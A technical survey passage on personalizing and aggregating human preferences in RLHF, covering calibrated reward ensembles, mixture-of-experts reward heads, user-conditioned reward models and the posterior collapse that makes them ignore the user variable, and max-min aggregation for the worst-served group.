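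The definition uses only the order of the scores, as if a policy trained on r_j always gave the higher-scoring of two answers. This is true only in the limit as β approaches zero. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative that replaces the bracket with the trained policy's odds, but they set it aside as harder to analyse. If each reward function favours its own drink by only 0.1, β is 0.1, and the reference model recommends both drinks equally often, then each policy recommends its favourite 73% of the time. The mixture then recommends coffee about 55% of the time instead of 60%. In this example, the answers match the population's 60/40 split only if each policy has no variety of its own and always recommends its favourite.

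### What calibration can and cannot guarantee

A calibrated ensemble may not match the real groups, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues therefore accept any calibrated ensemble. But calibrated ensembles can differ in how varied their answers are. Suppose people split 50/50 on every pair among coffee, tea and water. An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking the drinks coffee, water, tea and the other the reverse, is perfectly calibrated but never puts water first. An equally weighted ensemble of all six possible rankings is also perfectly calibrated, and it puts each drink first a third of the time. If every policy gives only its top answer, the population's outputs have 1 bit of entropy with two reward functions and 1.58 bits with six. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise data are not enough to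 determine how many people rank each answer highest. That would take richer data, such as rankings of several answers.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also computationally hard. Suppose there is one prompt with m possible answers and the developer knows the exact vote share for every pair. A perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions then exists, but no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = NP.

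Some tables of vote shares cannot come from people with consistent rankings. For example, coffee can't get 90% of the vote against tea if tea gets 90% against water and water gets 90% against coffee. Any one person's ranking agrees with at most two of these three results, so the three shares can add up to at most 200%, not 270%. A fast way to find ensembles would also be a fast way to recognize impossible tables. Halpern and colleagues show that such a method would solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is known to be hard. That problem gives a set of points with arrows between them and asks for an ordering in which as few arrows as possible point backwards.

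Approximate calibration takes few reward functions, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove this by drawing k people at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. On any pair, the sampled vote share has a variance of p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible draws is also at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an error no larger than that. Keeping the error to ε therefore takes no more than 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up.

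With 8 reward functions, the guaranteed squared error is 1/32, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points in the vote share. Reducing the typical error to 10 points takes 25 reward functions, and reducing it to 5 points takes 100. The argument proves that such ensembles exist but provides no method for finding one, because nobody can observe a person's complete reward function.

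A calibrated ensemble can still contain reward functions that almost nobody would endorse. Halpern and colleagues define a reward function's disagreement score as the probability that it orders a random pair differently from a random annotator. For any c of at least 2, they call a reward function an outlier if its score exceeds c times the lowest achievable score, plus (c + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers make up at most 1/(c − 1) of the ensemble's weight. A developer can remove them without new data by dropping the reward functions furthest from the ensemble's overall vote, up to that weight. The remaining ensemble has an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

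This guarantee is weak on contested questions. In MultiPref, one of the paper's datasets, the majority on an average pair is only 63%, so even the best reward function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. With c = 2 and an error of 1/32, a reward function would need a disagreement score above 127% to count as an outlier, which is impossible. Where the threshold does exclude reward functions, it might remove the sincere views of a small, unusual group. Removing outliers can therefore reduce the variety between users as well as the number of bad reward functions.

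### Building the ensemble one reward at a time

Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues add reward models one by one (forward stagewise additive modelling). They train the first to predict the share of votes for each answer, not just the majority's choice. They then calculate the ensemble's remaining error on each pair, p − p̂, where p is the observed vote share and p̂ is the ensemble's prediction. They train the next reward model so that σ(r(y) − r(y′)) is as close as possible to that error. After adding it, they recalculate all the weights and repeat.

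Suppose the first reward model puts coffee ahead of tea and 60% of raters agree. For the pair listed with coffee first, p̂ is 1 and the remaining error is −0.4. A sigmoid can't go below zero, so the second reward model gets closest to −0.4 by putting tea far ahead. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give a combined prediction of 0.6, which matches the raters. Each later reward model concentrates on the pairs that the ensemble still gets most wrong.

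Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority | Lowest possible error for one reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% | 0.137 or more |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | 0.058 or more |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% | 0.068 or more |
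| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% | 0.026 or more |

The last column is derived from the average majority and assumes an ideal reward function that matches the majority preference on every pair. The true minimum is higher if the size of the majority varies from pair to pair. Halpern and colleagues plot the calibration errors as curves and don't list the values. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models already had a lower error than the ideal single reward function. Gains from adding more models became small at around six.

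That benchmark is demanding in one respect, because the ideal reward function matches the majority's choice on every held-out pair. The measured errors also include noise from having few raters. With a true 60/40 split and four raters, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has an average measured error of 0.06.

In another respect the benchmark is too easy, because it restricts a single reward function to all-or-nothing votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model can predict a 60/40 split exactly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles predict votes better than an ordinary reward model. The case for an ensemble depends on policy training. At a low β, training turns the single reward's 60/40 split into a policy that chooses coffee nearly every time, while the ensemble still has a tea-first reward function with 40% of the weight.

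Halpern and colleagues measured how much the rewards varied. They sampled 100 answers to each of 50 prompts from one fixed model, ranked them with every reward model, and compared the rankings. The rankings differed noticeably, and were most alike for Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the rewards, so they did not measure within-user or between-user variety.

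Some hand-picked examples show the answer that each of the first five reward models ranks highest. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five top answers are cautious and neutral, and they differ mainly in tone, emphasis and length. If output modes are defined by the position an answer takes, these five reward models support only one mode for this question. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth reward models rank the same answer highest.

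### Heads that specialize by topic

Wang and colleagues examined what the heads of a mixture-of-experts reward model learn. In this design, a router sets how much weight each head, or expert, gets for a given prompt. They trained five heads on Reddit questions and answers without topic labels. With the standard loss, the router weighted the heads almost equally, with an entropy of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means exactly equal. The heads' reward gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. MiCRo gave similar results.

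The paper's own version, sparse MoE, uses the same network but adds three terms to the loss. The first pushes the router to concentrate its weight on few heads for each prompt, the second pushes it to use all the heads about equally across a batch, and the third penalizes correlation between the heads' reward gaps. The average correlation fell to 0.01, and together the heads covered all four broad topics in the data: academic questions, professional advice, cooking and fiction. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

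Heads became redundant in two ways when Wang and colleagues left out some of these terms. With only the first term, the router sent every prompt to the same head. With the first two terms but not the correlation penalty, the router spread prompts across all five heads, but the heads' reward gaps had a correlation of 0.78. Balanced use of the heads therefore doesn't show that they have learned different preferences.

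Even well-separated heads of this kind don't give users different rewards, because they specialize in kinds of question rather than kinds of people, and the router's only input is the prompt. Two people who ask the same cooking question get the same weights and the same reward for a given response, so between-user variety is zero for that prompt.

That changes if a developer adjusts the router for each user. Wang and colleagues froze the heads of a model trained on a general preference dataset and retrained only the router on 50 comparisons that expressed a particular preference. Average accuracy over seven preferences rose from 46.3% to 72.1% with sparse MoE, and from 43.9% to 53.5% with the standard version, which lacks the extra terms. The advantage nearly disappeared when the heads were trained on LMArena, a dataset of people's votes between chatbot answers, with final accuracies of 79.2%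 for sparse MoE and 78.7% for the standard version. On simulated individual users, sparse MoE gained 2.5 points, while the standard version lost 0.7.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies against the adjusted reward for two of the preferences. For creativity, the resulting policy won 53.0% of comparisons, against 45.5% for a policy trained on the unadjusted reward. The result for scientific rigour was similar. They did not measure how varied the answers were.

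### How many heads, and how many different answers

If a model has too few heads, people who disagree have to share one, but adding heads leaves each with less evidence to learn from. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 heads in single training runs. The heads became steadily less specialized as their number grew, meaning that each had a smaller advantage over the others on the prompts the router sent to it. A short description predicted a head's prompts best when there were 30 heads. They recommend choosing the number based on how complex the data are, which the developer has to judge.

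Extra heads can also duplicate one another. In the model with 20 heads, the router's weights for heads 4 and 7 had a correlation of 0.95 across prompts, and both heads specialized in requests for advice. Three other heads responded to requests for harmful or illegal content. Some overlap in topics is useful for variety between users, though. Two heads that respond to the same prompts but rank the answers differently could serve two kinds of user, whereas one head for cooking and another for law can't favor different recipes for different people.

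If each user gets a policy trained on one of K heads, variety between users can be at most log₂ K bits. Redundant heads lower this limit. For example, two of five reward models chose the same answer to the question about the most difficult sport. If equal numbers of users were assigned to each reward model and always received its top answer, the variety between users would be 1.92 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five answers differed. The effective number of answers would be 3.8 instead of five. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless favour small ensembles, partly because they think extreme personalization could create echo chambers.

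Giving each user their own weights, as in the router experiment, removes this limit. Suppose one head scores brevity and another scores warmth. A terse answer scores 1 and 0, a warm one 0 and 1, and a balanced one 0.6 on both. Users who care almost entirely about one quality get the terse or the warm answer, and users who weight the two equally get the balanced one, so two heads can support three different answers. But if the balanced answer scored only 0.45 on both, it would never come first, because one of the other two always has a weighted score of at least 0.5. And if both heads had learned to score brevity, changing the weights would not change which answer a user gets.

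## Reward models conditioned on a user variable, and when they ignore it

Wang and colleagues fitted the weights of reward heads to one person with 50 comparisons, an approach that takes a new round of training for every user. A user-conditioned reward model can avoid this. It infers a user variable z from a few of a person's earlier choices, then scores answers with one function, r(y, z), for all users. People get different rewards only if z differs between them and changes the scores. In several experiments, the trained reward model ignored z, so everyone got the same reward.

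### Inferring the user variable from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an influential design of this kind, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). It trains two networks together: an encoder, which infers z, and a reward model, which uses it. For a language model, the steps are:

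1. A language model converts each answer, together with its prompt, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
2. For each of a person's earlier comparisons (usually two to eight), the encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected answer.
3. An attention layer merges these results into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every coordinate of z.
4. The system draws z from this bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the reward model computes r(y, z) from z and the embedding of a new answer.

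The distribution should be narrow if the choices reveal a clear preference and wide if they don't. The developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person, but doesn't need to know anything else about that person.

Given z, the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)), as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Since nobody observes z, training should ideally average the probability of a person's choices over every possible z, weighted by a prior p(z). The prior is the distribution of z before the model has seen any choices, typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Computing that average is impractical, so VPL starts from a lower bound on its logarithm:

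log p(choices) ≥ E_{z∼q}[log p(choices | z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the encoder's distribution. We derive the bound by rewriting the average over p as an average over q, with an extra weight of p(z)/q(z) on each z. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives the right-hand side.

The training objective, averaged over users and their comparisons, is to maximize

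E_{z∼q}[log σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z))] − λ·KL(q ‖ p)

where y is the answer the person chose. (Papers on VPL write β for the weight λ, but it is separate from the KL coefficient used in training the policy.)

The first term is higher when z helps the reward model predict the person's choices. The second penalizes the encoder when its distribution over z differs from the prior. For one coordinate, the KL divergence is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²), which is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing individual training users and keeps the inferred values of z close to the prior, so a developer can train the policy on values drawn from the prior.

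Suppose half the users always choose coffee over tea and the other half always choose tea. The encoder could separate them by giving one group a mean of 2 and the other a mean of −2, with s = 1. The KL divergence is then 2 for every user. Without z, the reward model can't do better than predicting 50%, which gives a prediction loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per comparison. Using z can bring that loss close to zero. A separation this wide therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is below about 0.35.

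Variety also depends on how the system handles uncertainty about z. If it draws a new z for every answer, a person who has made few choices gets answers suited to several kinds of user, and the mix narrows as they make more choices. If it draws z once and keeps it, that person gets answers suited to one possible user, whose tastes may be quite different from theirs.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and each simulated user chose answers by only one of these ratings. With two types of user (helpfulness and honesty), a shared reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, and VPL predicted 74.8%. With all four types, the shared model predicted 53.5% correctly and VPL 61.5%.

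VPL still did better than the shared model when a quarter of a user's earlier choices were flipped. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions about z took half as many queries as choosing questions at random to reach the same performance.

### Prototypes, shared reward functions and written profiles

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models every user as a blend of K prototypes. User u has a non-negative weight w_{u,k} on each prototype k, and the weights add up to one. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only these K weights.

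One version, PAL-A, gives each user an ideal point in the space of embeddings, which is the weighted average of the prototypes' ideal points. Answers are better the closer they are to it. The other version, PAL-B, gives each user a preferred direction instead, which is a weighted average of K prototype directions g_k. The reward measures how well the answer's features f(y) match that direction:

r_u(y) = f(y)·(Σ_k w_{u,k} g_k) = Σ_k w_{u,k}·(f(y)·g_k)

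The right-hand side is a weighted sum of K reward functions that all users share. This form is known as reward factorization, usually written

r_u(y) = w_u·φ(y)

where φ(y) lists the K shared scores. It is a multi-head reward model with personal weights, and it assumes that people differ only in how much each score matters to them. That assumption can limit variety between users. If the weights can't be negative and every shared function scores coffee above tea, every user's reward does too, however much some of them like tea.

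The reward model's design affects how varied the outputs are for a user whose preferences fall between two groups. Suppose one PAL-A prototype represents a preference for 50-word answers, another represents a preference for 150-word answers, and the embedding records only length. A user with equal weights on both then has an ideal point at 100 words, and at a low β the policy settles on that length. But if a factorized reward has one function that scores length and another that scores brevity as its exact opposite, the two scores cancel for a user with equal weights. The reward is then the same for every length, so this user's policy keeps the reference model's variety.

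The methods LoRe and PReF estimate one set of weights for each user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that this ignores what similar users have in common and treats an estimate from three comparisons as if it were as reliable as one from thirty. They also cite a meta-learned version by Cai and colleagues (2026). Meta-learning generally means training a model to adapt to a new case from a few examples, and here the new case would be a new user.

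Variational reward factorization (VRF) turns each of a user's comparisons into a Gaussian and multiplies these Gaussians together to represent the user. Clear choices therefore count for more than ambiguous ones, and the user's distribution narrows as choices accumulate. Each shared reward function has its own Gaussian in the same space, and functions whose Gaussians are closer to the user's get more weight.

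VRF also moves its predicted probability closer to 50% when the shared functions give different reward gaps for a pair. If m is the weighted average of these gaps and v is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)) instead of σ(m). Suppose a user has a weight of 0.75 on a function that favours coffee by 2 and 0.25 on one that favours tea by 2. Then m is 1 and v is 3, and the predicted probability of choosing coffee falls from 73% to 66%. To predict 73% despite the variance, the model needs an m above 1. At a fixed β, a policy trained on that larger average gap is more sharply peaked.

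The user variable can also be text. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, in which a language model writes a short summary of the user from past conversations or choices. The reward model takes that summary as input along with each answer. Training alternates between the two models. The summarizer is rewarded more when the reward model assigns a higher probability to the user's actual choice, and the reward model then trains on the new summaries.

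People can read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a list of 512 numbers. But a summary can be too vague to tell users apart. On a dataset where users differ over cats and dogs, one summary from an untrained summarizer described a preference for "short, factual information", which could fit either group. After training, the summarizer named the animal. Training mattered more than the size of the summarizer. On the two-type UltraFeedback data, summaries from a trained 3-billion-parameter summarizer led to 69.9% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for summaries from GPT-4o.

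*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the reward model write a persona and a scoring rubric for each request, since the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones at home. It can also add scores based on the preferences of similar users. This helps with new users, but it makes the rewards of similar people more alike, which probably reduces variety between the outputs they get.

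### Accuracy for familiar and new users

A reward model may predict preferences well for people who contributed training data and fail for everyone else. Chen and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with one group of users who prefer longer summaries and a smaller group who prefer shorter ones. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices for users seen in training and 91.6% for unseen users, after ten comparisons from each. An earlier personalized version of DPO reached 91.0% for seen users but only 55.3% for unseen ones, the same as ordinary DPO. A length preference is unusually easy to infer, though, because almost any comparison reveals it.

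Lee and colleagues compared several designs on harder data, all built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. PersonalLLM consists of simulated users, here in its most diverse setting. TL;DR contains choices between Reddit summaries, with 150 training comparisons per seen user. PRISM contains the choices of real people from 75 countries in their own conversations with chatbots. Accuracies are in per cent:

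| | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.3 | 90.5 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

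Most of these designs do almost as well on unseen users as on seen ones. PReF is an exception, scoring 94.4% on PersonalLLM for seen users but 81.1% for unseen users. The more serious problem is that personalization adds little. VPL does worse than the shared model in every column, and even VRF gains only about two percentage points on TL;DR and PRISM. On PersonalLLM, the shared model already predicts nine choices in ten, so these simulated users agree far more than the "very diverse" label suggests.

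Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern on PRISM. For new conversations with users seen in training, PLUS reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a shared model, but PLUS and VPL both did poorly on unseen users. PLUS did much better on a simulated change of topic. After training on people who prefer cats or dogs, it predicted 93.7% of the choices of people who prefer rabbits or birds. A reward model that read the user's whole history instead of a summary predicted 72.5%, and VPL predicted 44.8%, no better than guessing.

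### How a reward model comes to ignore z

VPL's weak results in these comparisons could mean that its z is inaccurate or that its reward model doesn't use z. The second failure is called *posterior collapse*. The posterior is the encoder's distribution over z given a person's choices, and in a complete collapse it is the same for everyone. Posterior collapse is different from mode collapse, which concerns the policy's answers.

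Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked whether VPL ignores its user variable z by counting active units, the coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably from one test user to another. They trained VPL on the four-type UltraFeedback data with two Llama 3 models and three values of λ, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At every setting, 0% of the coordinates were active. Accuracy was between 56.9% and 57.3%, about the same as the 57.1% and 57.4% of reward models with no user variable.

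The KL penalty can't explain the collapse by itself. At λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, the wide separation between coffee and tea drinkers in the earlier example would add a penalty of only 0.000006, but it could reduce the loss by 0.69 per comparison. Weakening the penalty also didn't reliably prevent collapse. On the two-type data, about 90% of coordinates were active at λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, but none were at 3 × 10⁻⁷.

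Kim and Kim instead attribute this to how the two networks learn. Users' choices are noisy and hard to compress into a vector, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model also receives the full text of the prompt and answer, and it can predict many choices from that alone because some answers are better by almost anyone's standards. It therefore learns to rely on the text rather than z.

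This probably reinforces itself. Once the reward model gives z little weight, changing z hardly affects its predictions, so the encoder gets almost no training signal from them. Only the KL penalty still pushes the encoder in a consistent direction, and even a tiny penalty can return it to the prior if nothing opposes it. Kim and Kim's training curves fit this account. The encoder's output carried some information at first, then drifted until every mean was close to 0 and every standard deviation close to 1.

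A reward model that can work without z still loses accuracy by ignoring it. On a pair where two equally common types of user want opposite answers, no reward based on the text alone can exceed 50% accuracy. Nam and colleagues measured how much user information could help by giving a reward model the attributes each simulated user cared about. On their version of the four-type data, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 53.5% for a shared model. Since z could have improved accuracy substantially, collapse is a failure of training rather than a sign that users agree.

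Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, report the same failure in a setting where each user's data stay on their device. They attribute it more to the KL penalty, which can outweigh the prediction term when each device holds only a few choices. They also found that z gets little training signal if the base language model already has strong preferences. One of their remedies switches off the base model's preference at random in half of the training steps, so that the prediction has to come from z.

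### What swapped choices reveal

To test whether an encoder responds to a user's choices, Kim and Kim created an opposite user for each real one by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. Both users' comparisons contain the same texts, so any difference in the encoder's output must come from the choices.

In a working encoder, the swap reversed the sign of the means (μ_swap ≈ −μ) and left the standard deviations almost unchanged, because the two people have opposite tastes but give equally clear evidence of them. In a collapsed encoder, the swap changed neither. On a simple dataset of preferences about pets, VPL passed this test with a 3-billion-parameter model and collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one, which fits the idea that z is less necessary for a stronger reward model.

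The swap test is more specific than counting active units, because means can vary between users merely because they saw different prompts, even if the encoder ignores what they chose. This might explain why about 90% of VPL's coordinates were active on the two-type data at λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, even though its accuracy with the smaller model was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a shared reward model.

Even an encoder that passes the swap test doesn't help if the reward model ignores its output. Kim and Kim checked for this by replacing a person's z with random noise from the prior. With VPL, this barely changed how well the reward model predicted the person's choices.

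### Training the encoder on mirror images

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), turns the test into part of the training. It adds a loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η is a small weight and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first part is 0 if the two means point in opposite directions and 1 if they point in the same direction. The second part is 0 if the log-variances point in the same direction.

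SPL also reshapes the Gaussian over z, since a single Gaussian may be too simple to describe several kinds of preference. It shifts and rescales z twice. The encoder produces an additional vector c, which SPL splits into ½(c − c_swap), which changes sign when the choices are swapped, and ½(c + c_swap), which doesn't. The first part controls the shift, and the second controls the rescaling.

z rescales and shifts each coordinate of the answer's embedding before the reward model scores it. This lets z change how much different features of an answer count. If z only added the same amount to every score, it would not change how the answers compare.

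On the four-type data, SPL kept 82% of coordinates active with the smaller Llama model and 96% with the larger one. It raised accuracy to 61.6% and 62.2%, between four and five points above a shared model. On the two-type data, the gain was only about one point.

Tests with some components removed suggest that the reshaping step matters most. With the larger model, reshaping alone gave 59.1% accuracy and 11% active coordinates, and adding the mirror-image loss raised these to 62.1% and 94%. In another test, VPL with the mirror-image loss but no reshaping had 57.6% accuracy and 46% active coordinates.

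SPL was robust to noise, with 61.4% accuracy on the four-type data even when a quarter of all preferences were reversed. Scarce data hurt it much more. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, its accuracy was 58.1%, about one point above a shared model. In that test, 31% of VPL's coordinates were active, but it again did no better than the shared model.

### Why the original results look so different

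Poddar and colleagues' gain of 25 points on the two-type data is hard to reconcile with the later results:

| Study and base model | Two types, shared | Two types, VPL | Four types, shared | Four types, VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Nam and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | 58.1 | 58.4 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| Nam and colleagues, Qwen 3B | 58.8 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
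| Kim and Kim, Llama 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 57.1 |

Nam and colleagues used the original VPL code, and two of them had helped develop VPL, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain their results. They suspect that compressing a user's history into a fixed-length vector loses too much information, but the original experiments also used such a vector.

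The data are a more likely cause. For the two-type experiment, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed or either was undecided. The types always disagreed on the remaining pairs, so a shared model could only guess, and any improvement had to come from z. Kim and Kim's shared models scored over 62%, so many of their pairs can't have been real disagreements. Their reward model could learn a good deal from the text alone, and this is when they expect collapse. Nam and colleagues also removed pairs on which all users agreed, but their shared model scored 58%, which suggests that users still weren't evenly split on the rest.

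The training objectives also differed. Poddar and colleagues list a KL weight of 0 for the UltraFeedback experiments, which removes the second term, so nothing pulls the encoder back to the prior even if the reward model makes little use of z for a while. Kim and Kim always used a small positive weight.

The base models also differed, and no experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. But the original result shows that VPL can learn a useful z when fitting the data requires one. Fitting ordinary preference data doesn't require one, because people often agree.

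### What an ignored user variable does to variety

If the reward model ignores the user variable z completely, every user has the same reward and therefore the same optimal policy, so the mutual information between outputs and users, I(Y;Z), is zero. Storing more user profiles does not change this.

To detect a reward model that ignores z, a developer has to compare answers to the same prompt across different users. Sampling repeatedly for one user won't reveal the failure, and may even make the collapsed system look better. In the earlier example with four answers and two groups, working conditional policies at β = 0.1 gave each user 0.53 bits of variety. If the reward model ignored z and learned the average reward, each user would get the shared policy's 1.36 bits. A developer who sampled answers for only one user would mistake this for a personalized system that preserved variety unusually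 well.

Collapse can also be partial. The answers can't contain more information about a person's type than z does, so if z contains half a bit, the variety between types is at most half a bit. But policy training magnifies small differences in reward, so even a weak influence of z can give different users different answers when two answers have almost the same reward.

Reward accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to variety between users. SPL's reward model is over four points more accurate than a shared model on the four-type data, so the two must rank the answers differently on at least 4% of test pairs. But those pairs may not include the answers a trained policy would give.

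## Max-min aggregation: one policy for the worst-served group

Max-min aggregation deliberately gives everyone the same policy, which a reward model that ignores the user variable does by accident. Max-min aggregation uses a separate reward for each group, but the policy doesn't take the user's group as input, so any variety is among the answers a single user could get, rather than between users. The argument for the method is fairness, since a developer who can release only one model can at least try not to serve any group too badly.

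### The objective and the training loop

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, looks for the policy π that maximizes

min_u E[r_u(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r_u is the reward of group u and the average runs over prompts as well as answers. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges a collective decision by how well the worst-off person does. Group size doesn't appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the users determines the result if it is the worst served.

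Once each group has a reward model, training repeats three steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Calculate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Select the group with the lowest value.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the policy always recommends coffee, the tea drinkers have the lowest reward, so the next updates make tea more likely. This continues until the coffee drinkers have the lowest reward.

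### What a shared reward costs a distinctive group

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about ordinary training. Let F_u(π) be group u's expected reward under policy π minus the KL penalty, and let π_u be the policy that maximizes it. The group's *alignment gap* is F_u(π_u) minus F_u for the policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. According to the theorem, this gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/β², where ε is again the distinctiveness of the group's preferences and η is its share of the population. This lower bound is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences.

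The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, rewards that are linear in bounded features of the answer, and a policy that gives every answer some minimum probability. It also assumes that one group is clearly the most distinctive, because otherwise ε could be zero, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The proof omits a square in one step and the normalizing constant Z in another, so the constants in the result are less trustworthy than its direction.

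The closed form of the optimal policy gives an exact version. It implies that r_u(y) = β·log(π_u(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z_u, and substituting this into F_u gives

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π) = β·KL(π‖π_u)

In the earlier example with four answers and two groups, the shared policy at β = 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.09 for group A, which has 60% of the users, and a gap of 0.80 for group B.

This identity holds for any policy, including a max-min policy. No single policy can be optimal for two groups whose optimal policies differ, so max-min aggregation can only change how the gap is divided between them. In the example, it leaves both groups with a gap of 0.41.

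### Experiments with simulated groups

In the smaller of their two main experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training with one reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

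The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of opposed preferences. The table lists the percentage of each trained model's answers that beat those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The ratios compare how many users from each pair's first and second groups were in the single reward model's training data.

| Preferred answers | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
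|---|---|---|---|
| P1A: easy for a schoolchild | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1B: only for a PhD student in the field | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2A: concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2B: very informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3A: friendly and funny | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3B: unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

Each test used only 50 prompts. With 50 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. The win rates of 57.78% and 56.00% for P3A are therefore indistinguishable. Even the difference between 55.56% and 45.00% for P3B could easily be due to chance if taken alone, but it is more credible because the second group gained 10 to 15 points in all three pairs.

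The comparison with the 10:1 models may also overstate the benefit of max-min training. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the group rewards to 30 users from each group, so the max-min policy was apparently never trained with a scarce minority. Its advantage over a single reward trained on equal numbers from each group is at most 3 points for five of the six groups.

GPT-4 simulated the users and also judged the answers, so the win rates measure how well a model matches GPT-4's idea of each preference. If the judge had responded only to friendliness, the win rates for P3A and P3B would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 113%. The judge may also have favored better writing in general, or the excess could be due to chance.

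None of these experiments measured how varied the answers were. A policy that is friendly half the time and unfriendly the other half could have the same two win rates as one that always takes a neutral tone.

### The optimum is a policy for one weighted average

The max-min objective looks very different from ordinary reward training, but its solution has the same form. For any policy, the lowest group reward equals the lowest possible weighted average of the group rewards. An average can't be below its smallest term, and it equals that term when the worst-served group has all the weight. The problem is therefore to find

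max_π min_w { Σ_u w_u E[r_u(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) }

where the weights w_u are non-negative and add up to one. The expression in braces is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that a classical result, Sion's minimax theorem, then allows the maximum and minimum to change places. With the weights fixed, maximizing over policies is ordinary reward training, so the solution is

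π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(Σ_u w\*_u r_u(y)/β)

where w\* is the set of weights for which the best achievable value is lowest. In their own test with positive and short film reviews, the weights settled at 0.386 for sentiment and 0.614 for brevity.

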